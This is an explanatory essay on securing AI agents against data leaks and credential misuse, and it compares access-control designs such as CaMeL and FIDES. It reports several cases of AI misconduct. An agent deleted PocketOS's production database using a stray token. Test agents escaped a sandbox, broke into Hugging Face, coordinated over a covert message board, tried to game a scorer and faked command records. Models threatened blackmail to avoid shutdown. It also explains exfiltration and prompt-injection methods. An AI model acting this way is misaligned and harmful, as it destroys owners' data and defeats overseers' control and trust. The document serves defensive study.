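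Most agents also need a channel to their model. If another company hosts the model, everything the model reads has to reach that company, so giving the agent broad read access means disclosing a wide range of data to it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that even harnesses on a customer's own machines may send prompts, retrieved material and tool results to the model's provider.

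Sending text to a model provider counts as exfiltration if the provider isn't entitled to have it. A contract might cover a company's code but not its patients' records, and few companies intend to share production passwords with anyone. Ten transmissions to the same provider are probably not ten times as harmful as one, and the number mainly indicates how long the problem went uncorrected. A company can avoid this exposure by running the model itself, or reduce it by removing secrets before the text reaches the model.

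### What can be undone

A leak usually can't be reversed in the way that a change can. The table compares a changed file with two kinds of leak.

| Harm | How people find out | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed or deleted file | Something stops working, or a comparison shows the change | Restore an earlier copy | Any work since that copy, and whatever happened in the meantime |
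| A leaked key | Often only when somebody misuses it | Replace the key | Whatever anyone did with the old one |
| A leaked medical record | Perhaps never | None | The disclosure itself |

Some changes are also permanent, such as a payment to a criminal or an email to every customer, but a company can reverse many others if it has kept copies. Copies don't help with a leaked medical record, because the company can't remove it from a stranger's memory or hard drive. OpenAI warns that disclosure "cannot always be undone". It adds that requiring approval for an outgoing message doesn't undo the agent's reading of sensitive records, or stop those records from leaving by another permitted route.

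Replacing keys on a schedule works well against leaks through a narrow channel. Suppose an outsider learns one bit a night from whether the billing agent's run succeeded. Learning a complete 240-bit key would take about eight months. If the company replaces the key every 30 days, the outsider never gets more than 30 bits of any key, and the remaining 210 are far too many to guess. Scheduled replacement does nothing against leaks through a free-text report, which can carry the whole key on the first night.

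Even a very narrow channel doesn't protect personal information as well as it protects bulk data. A hospital's full archive is bulk data, but whether a named patient has HIV is one bit, as is whether two companies plan to merge. The number of bits in a secret indicates how hard it is to move, but is a poor measure of how much harm it does.

### Blocking network access

Without network access, the billing agent couldn't have made the web requests that ShadowLeak relied on. Blocking access would have little effect on its work because it can use local copies, but an agent that reviews published research would lose most of its material.

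The agent's report could still leak data if it can contain links or images. When the engineer opens the report, their computer may fetch an image from a web address in which the agent has put the data. PromptArmor found that some chat apps make this easier by automatically fetching link previews, so the data leaves as soon as the agent's message appears. OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through such apps, was vulnerable to this by default when used with Telegram. Limiting the report to plain text with no active links closes this route, but the password can still be in the text, where anyone with access to the report can read it.

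A network block also has to cover everything the agent uses. Tool servers outside the sandbox may have their own connections, and the harness needs an outside connection to reach the model unless the company runs the model itself. A hosted agent such as Deep Research sends its requests from the provider's network, where the customer's block has no effect.

### Approving destinations

A company could instead let the agent contact only certain sites. This works well if the agent needs only three internal services, but *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes it as impractical for general retrieval tools, which have to reach many different sources.

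Even a short list of approved sites can let secrets out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that starts at an approved site can end at an attacker's. Checking the final destination as well as the first address helps. A genuine site can also reveal an agent's requests to strangers, as Hugging Face's download counter did. If an approved domain's registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and receive whatever agents send there.

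Users often approve a tool without seeing what it will send. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* notes that someone who approves "web search" doesn't see the individual addresses or search terms. Detailed logs may not help either, because they often shorten addresses and leave out the part with the stolen data.

Even a tool that seems narrow can leak secrets. RyotaK describes a command for viewing GitHub issues that also accepted full web addresses, so an agent permitted only to view issues could have sent a secret to any server by putting it in an address. Anthropic now passes the command through a script that accepts only an issue number. This works because it restricts both what the agent can send and where.

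Strict lists can also lead to approval fatigue, as OpenAI warns, or to workarounds. TechRadar reports another case, in which the approved connection to a company's documentation blocked an assistant, so an employee used a new access token to get in another way.

### Checking each address

OpenAI's defence, called Safe Url, checks the exact URL instead of the site. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, builds an index of URLs it finds on the public web. ChatGPT may open a URL automatically only if it is in that index. A URL that contains somebody's home address or password almost certainly won't be, because nobody had a reason to publish it. If a URL isn't in the index, ChatGPT either looks for another source or warns the user. According to OpenAI's help pages, every link to a site that has asked OpenAI not to index it needs confirmation.

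This check would have stopped the original ShadowLeak request, but an agent can still leak information by choosing among addresses that are already public. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security research blog, notes that the owner of a fairly large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper, according to the post. The check therefore limits a channel that could carry a whole document to 5 or 6 bits per request. That protects the 10-megabyte file in the earlier table quite well, but the 40-character key poorly.

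Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or caching the response so that a second request never reaches the site. An attacker would then need a separate address for each possible symbol in each position. For a 40-character key with 64 possible symbols, that comes to 40 × 64 = 2,560 indexed pages, which is inconvenient but not impossible. Limiting how many unfamiliar sites or pages the agent can open would more predictably reduce how much it can leak, but would also interrupt legitimate research.

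The check protects only the parts of a product that use it. Embrace The Red found that OpenAI had left an earlier version of the check out of some of its apps, and warns that individual developers may not know it exists. The check also doesn't stop the agent from following hostile instructions, so a hijacked agent can still write a misleading report.

### Reviewing what comes out

The last chance to stop a leak is to inspect the output before anyone outside can see it. Software does this quickly, but it mostly looks for familiar patterns. Radware's encoded address and Microsoft's altered key both got through because the secrets no longer matched those patterns.

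A person who reads the content can catch things that pattern matching misses, such as a customer's illness mentioned in a billing report. But reviewers also get approval fatigue, and nobody can see a key encoded in an agent's choice of words or order of paragraphs. Reviewing can even cause a leak. PromptArmor describes an attack in which a filter blocked a reply containing a malicious image link. The developer investigating it opened the reply in a log viewer that displayed images, which could still send the data. Reviewers need a viewer that shows raw text and loads no remote content.

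Lampson's idea of letting the customer determine what goes into a channel suggests a stricter kind of review, in which the agent fills in a form. The billing agent could choose one of 16 causes, one of the company's 50,000 files and a line number up to 1,000. Those choices carry about 30 bits, so a 240-bit key would take nine reports. The engineer would lose the written explanation but could look up the reported line each morning. If a report were used to carry part of a key, that line would almost always be unrelated to the fault.

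## How information read now can serve a later attack

On Monday night the billing agent opens a configuration file and reads the password for the customer database. Its report doesn't mention the password, and nothing leaves the company. On Thursday, while investigating another fault, the agent logs in with the password and changes 312 customer records in an attempt to correct them. Its write access still covers only one folder and one draft report, but the database accepts anyone who has the password.

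Unlike exfiltration, a later attack can use information the agent has read without sending it outside the company. The same agent, a later session or another agent that reads its notes can use it. An outsider who takes over the agent by prompt injection can also make it use a password it has read, even if the outsider never sees the password. Limiting how many bits can leave the company doesn't prevent any of this.

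Four kinds of information are useful in this way.

| Information | What the billing agent might read | A later use |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The database password | Logging in and changing records |
| Maps of systems and their weaknesses | Which scripts write to the customer database, and that nobody reviews them | Choosing where to plant a harmful change |
| Facts that give leverage over people | A ticket in which an employee admits an expensive mistake | Threatening to tell the employee's manager |
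| Knowledge of how the agent is tested | The rules that trigger a security alert | Misbehaving only where no rule applies |

Credentials turn read access directly into write access, so it is possible to work out how far they extend an agent's permissions.

### Effective authority

An agent's effective authority is everything it can read or change once it uses the credentials it can find. To calculate it, start with the permissions that somebody granted the agent, and call this set A₀. List every credential that A₀ lets the agent read. Then add whatever those credentials permit, leaving out any resource the agent has no way to connect to. The result is A₁, which may let the agent read more credentials, so the next round starts from there:

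Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ {permissions from credentials readable under Aₙ, on resources the agent can reach under Aₙ}

Rounds only add permissions, and a company has a finite number of them, so eventually a round adds nothing. The set of permissions at that point is the agent's effective authority. Mathematicians call a set built by repeating a rule until nothing new appears a closure.

Suppose an agent can write only to one project folder but can also read a settings file containing a token for a test database. Somebody once copied a backup of the company's server settings into that database, and the backup includes the password for the production database, which holds real customer records.

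| Round | Credential the agent can now read | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None used yet | Writing to the project folder, reading the settings file |
| 1 | The test database's token | Reading and changing the test database |
| 2 | The production password, in the backup | Reading and changing the production database |
| 3 | Nothing new | Nothing |

After two rounds, an agent with write access to one folder controls the production database. Removing the token from the settings file would stop the agent from gaining anything in the first round, even though the backup would still contain the production password. Deleting the password from the backup instead would protect production but leave the test database open. Blocking the agent's connections to both databases would protect both, because the calculation includes only resources the agent can reach.

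Shrinking the writable folder would not help, because every step after the start depends on what the agent can read. Someone who checks only write permissions could therefore approve this agent as safe.

When agents share notes, their access needs to be assessed jointly. One agent may be able to read a database password but have no network connection, while another can connect to the database but can't read the password. If the first leaves the password where the second will find it, the second can log in.

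The calculation is likely to give too small an answer, because nobody has a complete list of the credentials in a company's files. It also leaves out software flaws, which a capable agent may be able to exploit without any credential.

### PocketOS

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The database was on Railway, a cloud hosting service. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April, based on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane.

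In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found a Railway token stored on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had told it to delete anything. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make this difference obvious.

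Crane adds that the token was in a file unrelated to the agent's task, and that he had created the token only to add and remove web domains. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports his account that the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and tried to fix it by deleting the volume. Railway doesn't say which file held the token. The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence about its reasons, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

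The agent could read a file containing a token that let it delete a database on somebody else's servers, so its effective authority expanded in one step. A sandbox that restricted only which files the agent could change would not have prevented this, because the agent didn't need to change any.

Railway recovered the data. Its website had always delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, but requests sent directly to its servers took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both. This would limit the damage from a similar mistake, but an agent with the same token could still read everything in the account.

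### Where credentials turn up

Stray credentials seem to be common. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests on several AI agents by the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. One of four recurring problems was that agents could read credentials in plain text. The team found these credentials in code repositories, settings files, command histories, files that store logins for other programs, and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts.

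Developers often follow older advice to put credentials in environment variables to avoid saving them to disk. This is reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment, but an agent that can run commands there can display all the variables.

Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so the red team could collect the credentials and use them elsewhere. Blocking the network connections slowed the team down but did not protect the credentials, because the team could often persuade the agent to reveal them in the chat, a little at a time.

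NVIDIA doesn't give the number of agents tested or the share that exposed credentials. It also recommends its own sandbox among other products. But the locations it lists are ordinary, and an agent with permission to read a whole computer could read all of them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software packages from an internal store called Artifactory, but they were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet.

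OpenAI's technical report gives a detailed timeline of the attack. Much of the attack followed the pattern of effective authority, in which each credential led to the next.

| Date | What agents obtained by reading | What agents then did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, in a public dataset | Shared them with other agents and used some to get in |
| 11 July | Production credentials, from the settings of a Hugging Face server | Shared them, and another agent used one to obtain credentials for cloud storage |
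| 11–12 July | A credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters of servers | Listed about 54 destinations |
| 11–13 July | A key to the company's private network | Got past the protections around its code and copied private repositories |
| 13 July | A key for the code repositories | Changed a private repository and proposed the change for merging, without success |

The agents had administrator access across several clusters less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on one Hugging Face server. The credential that listed 54 destinations gave them only read access to the first cluster's inventory, but an attacker can use an inventory to find targets.

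The agents achieved all this partly by reading information and partly by exploiting several previously unknown flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face. For example, the server exposed its settings because an agent had uploaded a dataset designed to make it return its own files. But without the leaked user credentials, the agents would have needed another way to upload that dataset.

The agents used Artifactory to share what they found. Its cache showed which packages other agents had fetched, so some agents noticed that they were not alone. They began leaving messages in the names of folders in the cache, which required no more permission than installing a package. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*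 (2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI and METR agree on how the attack began and how it spread, but their reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI's draws partly on METR's work. METR did not check OpenAI's claims. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI, where they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information.

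### What the agents were looking for

The agents' motive is less certain than their actions. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they wanted answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI likewise describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do.

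METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so a list of solutions would have been little use to them. Across many attempts, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

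To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data that was supposed to prove it had broken into the target. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had concluded from a public paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check the record of their actions to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the generated flag.

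The agents therefore worked hard to defeat a check that didn't exist. Some developed a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. METR found at least 96 examples of this among about 1,300 records (roughly 7 per cent), all apparently small trials. The same effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records of earlier tests that would reveal how the scorer worked.

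The information that contributed most to the attack may have been a published description of a test, which no company would classify as a secret. The description was also wrong about the test the agents were taking. Inaccurate information about how an agent is tested can still cause harm if the agent acts on it.

### A different model, six days later

On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens. Six days later, agents in a separate test run found key material that earlier agents had left in a publicly readable part of Artifactory's cache. The later agents, which OpenAI says ran on a different model, used this material to create an administrator token that Artifactory accepted.

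The first agents didn't have to remember anything, and the later ones didn't have to break in the same way. This also makes it hard to judge the timing of a leak. Even if a company checks an agent's behaviour when it reads a credential and finds nothing wrong, the danger remains as long as another agent can find the copy.

On the same day, agents noticed that the machine they were running on had a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They obtained a program that exploited the flaw, adapted it and took control of the machine. They knew which published attack to try from the version number, which is not a secret and which programmers often need to know.

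The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would behave this way. The agents' job was to break into software, many of their tasks were impossible, and training had made the main model unusually persistent. In early experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product settings could reduce attacks on infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. PocketOS is a better guide to everyday work in this respect, since its agent was doing a routine coding task.

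### Using facts about people

In an experiment published in June 2025, Anthropic tested whether agents would use personal information as leverage. It gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. The agent learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the agent down that afternoon. Its instructions gave it a goal that conflicted with the firm's new direction, but nobody suggested blackmail to it.

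Many of the models nevertheless threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Explicit instructions not to use personal matters as leverage made the threats less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

Critics called the situation contrived, and Anthropic acknowledged much of this. Its researchers had put the two important facts close together among a few emails and left the agent few other ways to avoid the shutdown. Anthropic also said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The rates are therefore poor estimates of how often an office assistant would blackmail somebody.

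Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often when it stated that the scenario was real (55.1 per cent of runs) than when it stated that the scenario was a test (6.5 per cent). The model may behave worse when it thinks the stakes are real, or the runs in which it questioned the scenario may have differed in other ways.

Later Claude models did much better. Anthropic reported a large improvement on tests of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. But the new model also recognised tests more often, and some of Anthropic's experiments indicated that suppressing this recognition made its behaviour somewhat worse. The original rates are now mainly of historical interest, but a low rate is harder to interpret than it was.

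Unlike the agent in the experiment, the billing agent can't send email, so its narrow write access would prevent it from threatening most of the people it reads about. It could still put a threat in its report, where the engineer would see it. An outsider who hijacked the agent might prefer to learn the embarrassing fact and send the threat themselves, but they would need a way to get the fact from the agent.

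### Keeping credentials out of readable places

The simplest defense is to remove credentials from everything the agent can read. In the worked example, deleting one token reduced the agent's effective authority from the production database to a single folder, whether the agent was honest, confused or hijacked.

NVIDIA recommends storing credentials in a secrets manager, a separate service that gives each credential only to the program that needs it. This leaves fewer places to protect but makes the manager a very valuable target. During the July incident, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the manager that OpenAI used. The agent therefore must not have access to the credential that opens the manager either.

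Removing credentials also requires finding them. Automatic searches may miss an ordinary password, or a credential in an old backup. The engineer who created or approved the PocketOS token might not have thought to look for it months later in a file about something else.

Claude Code's sandbox can block listed files and remove a named environment variable before a command runs, according to Anthropic's documentation. Both rules suit a credential whose location the user already knows.

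### Supplying credentials through a proxy

When a task needs a credential, a proxy like the one Claude Code uses for GitHub keeps it hidden from the agent, so the agent can't copy it into notes that another agent or a later session might read.

While the agent is running, however, it can do anything the proxy allows. If a proxy had hidden the PocketOS token but forwarded every request to Railway, the agent could still have deleted the volume. To prevent that, either the token must lack permission to delete volumes or the proxy must check what each request does and refuse deletions.

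### Short-lived tokens

A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it the next day. NVIDIA advises giving an agent a short-lived, narrow token for each task and cancelling it as soon as the task ends. Railway's newer connection for agents also uses short-lived tokens, and the customer chooses which projects the tokens cover.

A short-lived token might well have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The token was left over from an earlier job, so it would probably have expired before the agent found it. But a short lifetime gives little protection against an agent that uses a token immediately, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

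In one case from the July incident, narrow permissions limited what an agent could read. The agent obtained temporary credentials from a Hugging Face server and used them to read information about that server. When it tried to list other parts of the cluster and read their secrets, the system blocked the requests because the credentials, though still valid, didn't permit them.

Expiry also fails to limit access if an agent can issue its own tokens. The agents that recovered Artifactory's signing key on 19 July could create a new administrator token whenever an old one expired. A company that relies on short-lived tokens has to protect the signing key more carefully than any individual token.

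### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but gives no access, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. A company might leave one in a settings file that the billing agent has no reason to use. OpenAI has said it is adding deception-based tripwires to its research systems, though its report doesn't describe them.

Decoy credentials could have given an early warning in July. Before sharing the 14 user credentials, the agent checked that they gave write access. If one had been a decoy that Hugging Face was monitoring, the check would have raised an alarm about 19 hours before the first Hugging Face server disclosed its settings.

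An alarm only helps if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity from the same kind of test. Responders traced it to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A decoy credential raises an alarm only when someone uses it. An agent could read the decoy, or use only the real credential beside it, without setting off the alarm. It could also learn which credentials are decoys from the company's security plans, so the agent must not be able to read those plans.

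### Limits on memory between sessions

Emptying the billing agent's notes folder each morning would prevent Thursday's session from finding a password that Monday's session had copied there. It would also make it harder for an attacker to plant instructions that affect later sessions. NVIDIA's red team manipulated some agents' memory files directly.

Emptying the agent's notes means it has to rediscover useful facts, such as which team imports customers. It also does little good if the password is still in the configuration file, because a new session with the same read access can read it again. Emptying the notes helps mainly when the company has since moved or deleted the information.

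Agents can also keep information in places that nobody intended as memory. METR notes that restarting an agent's environment during the July incident would have returned the agent's own memory to an earlier state, but its messages on the board would have remained. OpenAI found that agents sometimes wrote notes into shared systems as external memory, and that other agents came across them. A limit on memory therefore has to cover every place that one session can write to and another can read, including caches and folder names.

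Information an agent reads now may also serve a later attack through training. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, removed the shared credential from new tests and blocked the paths that agents had exploited. Two days later, agents found a new way to exchange messages through Artifactory. Their model had trained while the earlier message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication in rare cases. This suggests that the model had learned to look for such channels, which emptying a folder would not undo, though METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

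### Information that these measures leave behind

Most of these measures apply only to credentials. A proxy can hide a password because the agent needs only the access it provides. But the billing agent has to understand how the systems fit together to do its investigation, so a proxy can't hide that information. To explain the fault, the agent has to learn that a script in the sales team's code can add hundreds of customers without a currency, and an attacker could use the same knowledge to stop the billing job on purpose.

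A company can make what an agent has learned about its systems less useful for an attack by fixing the weaknesses the agent could exploit. Suppose an import script can add a customer without a currency, and such a customer stops the billing job. Once the job is changed to reject that customer and carry on with the others, knowing about the script no longer lets anyone stop the job. But the next change may introduce a new weakness, and an agent that reads all the code may find it before an engineer does.

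Software can sometimes remove personal information without affecting the agent's work. The billing agent needs the ticket's import request but not the personal comments below it, so software could remove the comments before the agent reads the ticket. The software will miss some harmful remarks, because a remark that looks innocent can be damaging when read by someone who knows the context. Once the agent has read a damaging fact, that fact can't be revoked the way a password or token can.

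The company's internal knowledge of testing is easier to keep from the agent. Few billing faults require the agent to read the rules for security alerts or the code that evaluates its own behaviour, so the company can store both in a separate repository. It can't do much about published papers, which may be in the model's training data even if the agent has no access to the web.

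## Access that changes with the task and with what has been read

An engineer who sets the billing agent's permissions on Monday afternoon doesn't know which documents it will need that night or which secrets it will come across. The engineer can grant broad read access and narrow write access, or grant access only to the billing code and its log and accept that the agent may not find the cause. Either way, the permissions stay the same all night. In three other designs, they change. Software can derive them from each task, the agent can request them as it works, or the agent can read widely but lose the ability to send data out once it has read something sensitive or untrusted.

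### Permissions derived from the task

A fixed, narrow grant of access that suits one task often fails to suit the next. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant whose user wants a summary of the open issues in one GitHub project. The task needs two read-only tools. But if the user connects the assistant with GitHub's older type of access token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can open. Security researchers reported in 2025 that text planted in a public project could lead an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A token that could only read the one project would have prevented this. But that token would not suit the user's next task, repairing a failing build, which requires write access, and the task after that may concern a different project.

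Software could instead set new permissions for each task, but it needs a safe basis for choosing them. Christodorescu and colleagues extend their GitLab example to show this. After the agent comments on one numbered issue, the user asks it to summarize that issue. By then, the model's context (all the text it is working from) may include comments by strangers. If the software uses that context to set the new permissions, a stranger can influence them. Clearing the context first is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned.

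*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes Conseca, a system that avoids this problem. A separate model, which is not given web pages or similar material, writes the permissions from the user's request and other trusted information. Ordinary software then enforces them. In the billing case, that model would not be given the ticket that names the sales team's script, because outsiders can write tickets.

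Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving an agent only the tool it needs for the current step of a plan. If the plan is to add up some costs and then email the total, the agent can't send email while it is adding, even if it reads instructions to do so. Someone still has to write the plan before the work starts, which is hard for an investigation.

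### Permissions requested as the work proceeds

If an agent can ask for access when it needs it, nobody has to predict the task. Sharma and Grossman built AC4A to enforce such permissions for agents that call software directly and for agents that operate web pages. For example, a user might let an agent read a calendar for June 2026, and the agent might then try to read June and July.

1. The calendar application has already arranged its contents in a hierarchy of years, months and days.
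2. A function supplied by the application works out what the call requires, which is permission to read both months.
3. AC4A subtracts what the user has granted. July remains, so AC4A refuses the call.
4. The agent receives an error, and the user can see exactly which permission was missing.

AC4A hides the protected parts of a web page before the agent sees it. Parts that nobody has listed stay visible, so a site redesign can expose something that was previously hidden.

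After a refusal, the agent can ask the user for the missing permission, look for another way, or have a model draft the permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, the model grants the permission itself. Sharma and Grossman call this "YOLO" and say it provides no security beyond a log.

Sharma and Grossman tried AC4A with Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent could read the calendar for June but not July, couldn't add an event when it only had permission to read, and couldn't fetch card details without further permission. The tests show that the checks work, but not how many tasks an agent completes this way or how often it has to ask for permission. Sharma and Grossman also leave open which permissions a task should have.

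If the billing agent could read only the billing code and its log at the start, it would have to ask for access three times: to the customer database's log, the ticket and the sales team's script.

The person answering permission prompts may also suffer from approval fatigue. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been sound, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness.

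### Permissions with a price

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme called elastic least privilege, which gives the agent a reason to ask for less. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, within a boundary its owner has set. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills slowly. When the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed. The agent can see how much of the budget each permission will use before asking for it, and can return a permission early to use less.

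The price per minute is

cost = s × Σ(h × w)

where the sum covers every permission the agent has borrowed. The weight w reflects how powerful the permission is, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s grows as the session approaches a combination that the company forbids, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties and 3 when it has two. The software refuses the third at any price.

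In a simulated example, an agent has to repair a failing build in a public project. It has already read public issues, which count as untrusted, so borrowing permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Borrowing permission to write as well would add a second property and use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then both reads and writes for another six before returning both permissions, uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240 units.

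In another simulation, a planted instruction directs the agent to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows read access to eight private projects before its budget runs out, but it never publishes anything. The software refuses to let it publish because it has already combined untrusted text with private data, and publishing would add the third property. The software still refuses after the read permissions expire, because the model still has the text. Parkinson and colleagues therefore let permissions expire but count the three properties across the whole session.

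They acknowledge that banning the combination prevented the leak in this example, and that the price only limited how much private code the agent could collect. They also chose the numbers to illustrate the scheme and have not tested it with real agents, which might ignore the prices or request so few permissions that they don't finish the job. The earlier experiment in which tools carried privilege labels suggests that models would differ a lot in how they respond. The scheme also counts only permissions that it issued itself, so it would not count the authority an agent gains from a password in a readable file.

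### Rules for secrecy and for integrity

The idea that reading a secret should restrict later writing is much older than agents. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula set out rules for computers that held military documents at several levels of secrecy. A user may not read anything above their own level or write anything to a level below it. The rule about writing applies even to trusted officers, because the programs they run have the same access they do. Without the rule, a program with a hidden purpose could copy a secret document into a public file, much as a hijacked agent could.

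Kenneth Biba reversed both rules to protect the integrity, or trustworthiness, of information. His rules forbid a user to read from a less trusted level or write to a more trusted one. For example, a program that calculates salaries may not take figures from a public comment page, and a program that handles public comments may not alter the salaries. *SPA* (2026) applies both confidentiality and integrity rules to agents. Sensitive data should not reach anyone unauthorised to receive it, and untrusted data should not influence actions that require trustworthy input.

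Applied literally, these rules leave the billing agent very few places to write. To protect secrecy, the agent must have the level of the most secret document it may read. If it may read the payroll, it may write only where every reader is cleared for the payroll. The engineer probably isn't, so the agent may not write even the draft report, let alone post to a public website. To protect integrity, an agent that reads strangers' tickets must have the lowest level, so it may not change the billing code. An agent can still read broadly, but only if almost nobody outside the most restricted group can see what it writes.

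Labels that follow the data make this more practical, because the agent's level then depends on what it has read so far, not on everything it could read. Microsoft describes a system in which every piece of data carries one label for trust and another for confidentiality, and anything derived from the data inherits them. The confidentiality label can be a list of the people allowed to read the data. If z derives from x and y, the rule for its label, as Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give it, is

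label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The symbol ⊔ means the join of two labels, which is the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both. Trusted data joined with untrusted data is untrusted. When the labels are lists of readers, only people on both lists may read the result. The table applies this to the billing agent, using invented lists.

| Document the agent opens | Who may read the document | Who may read what the agent writes next |
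|---|---|---|
| Billing log | Engineering, finance | Engineering, finance |
| Import ticket | Engineering, sales, support | Engineering |
| Import script | Engineering, sales | Engineering |
| A personnel file | Personnel | Nobody |

After reading the script, the agent can still report to the engineer. It can't tell the sales team about the fault in their own script, because it has also read the billing log, which the team isn't allowed to see. If it then opens a personnel file by mistake, it can't report to anyone. This holds even if the agent used nothing from the file, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context influenced its text.

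As the agent reads more, its labels get stricter and never relax by themselves. In a long enough investigation, they can spread until the agent can't continue. The two best-known designs from 2025 try to prevent this by controlling what the model sees.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that prevents the model that plans the work from seeing untrusted data. CaMeL uses two models, as Willison proposed in 2023.

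1. The first model receives only the user's request. It writes a plan in the form of a program that calls tools in a certain order.
2. When a tool returns a result, the system stores it in a variable, a named container that the first model can refer to but can't look inside.
3. If the plan needs a detail from the result, such as an address in an email, a second model extracts it. This model is "quarantined", which means that it can't call any tools.
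4. The system keeps track of where each value came from, so that it can check a tool call against a policy before carrying it out.

An instruction planted in an email can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the data the plan uses. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door and said the daughter's ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL followed its plan correctly and gave the attacker access. A policy that accepts only IDs from trusted sources would have stopped this, but it would also have blocked the owner's genuine request unless she approved it separately.

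The fixed plan is a more serious limitation for exploratory work. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and final response would solve it whatever the data contained. Forwarding the latest invoice to an accountant is data-independent because it doesn't require reading the invoice. Finding out why the billing job fails isn't, because a plan could include the step "open the ticket that the log mentions" only if the model already suspected that a ticket was involved.

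### FIDES: choosing when to look

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed FIDES to let the planning model look at hidden data and accept the consequences.

1. Every tool result arrives with a label for trust and a label for confidentiality.
2. If the result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES puts it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no. Or it can open the variable, in which case the context takes on the stricter label.
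4. Before each tool call, a policy engine outside the model compares the labels with the tool's policy, then allows or blocks the call.

Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies that cover most cases. The first allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data led to the call and supplied the details that matter. The second allows a tool to send data out if every recipient is allowed to read the data. Tools that send data need to satisfy only one of the two.

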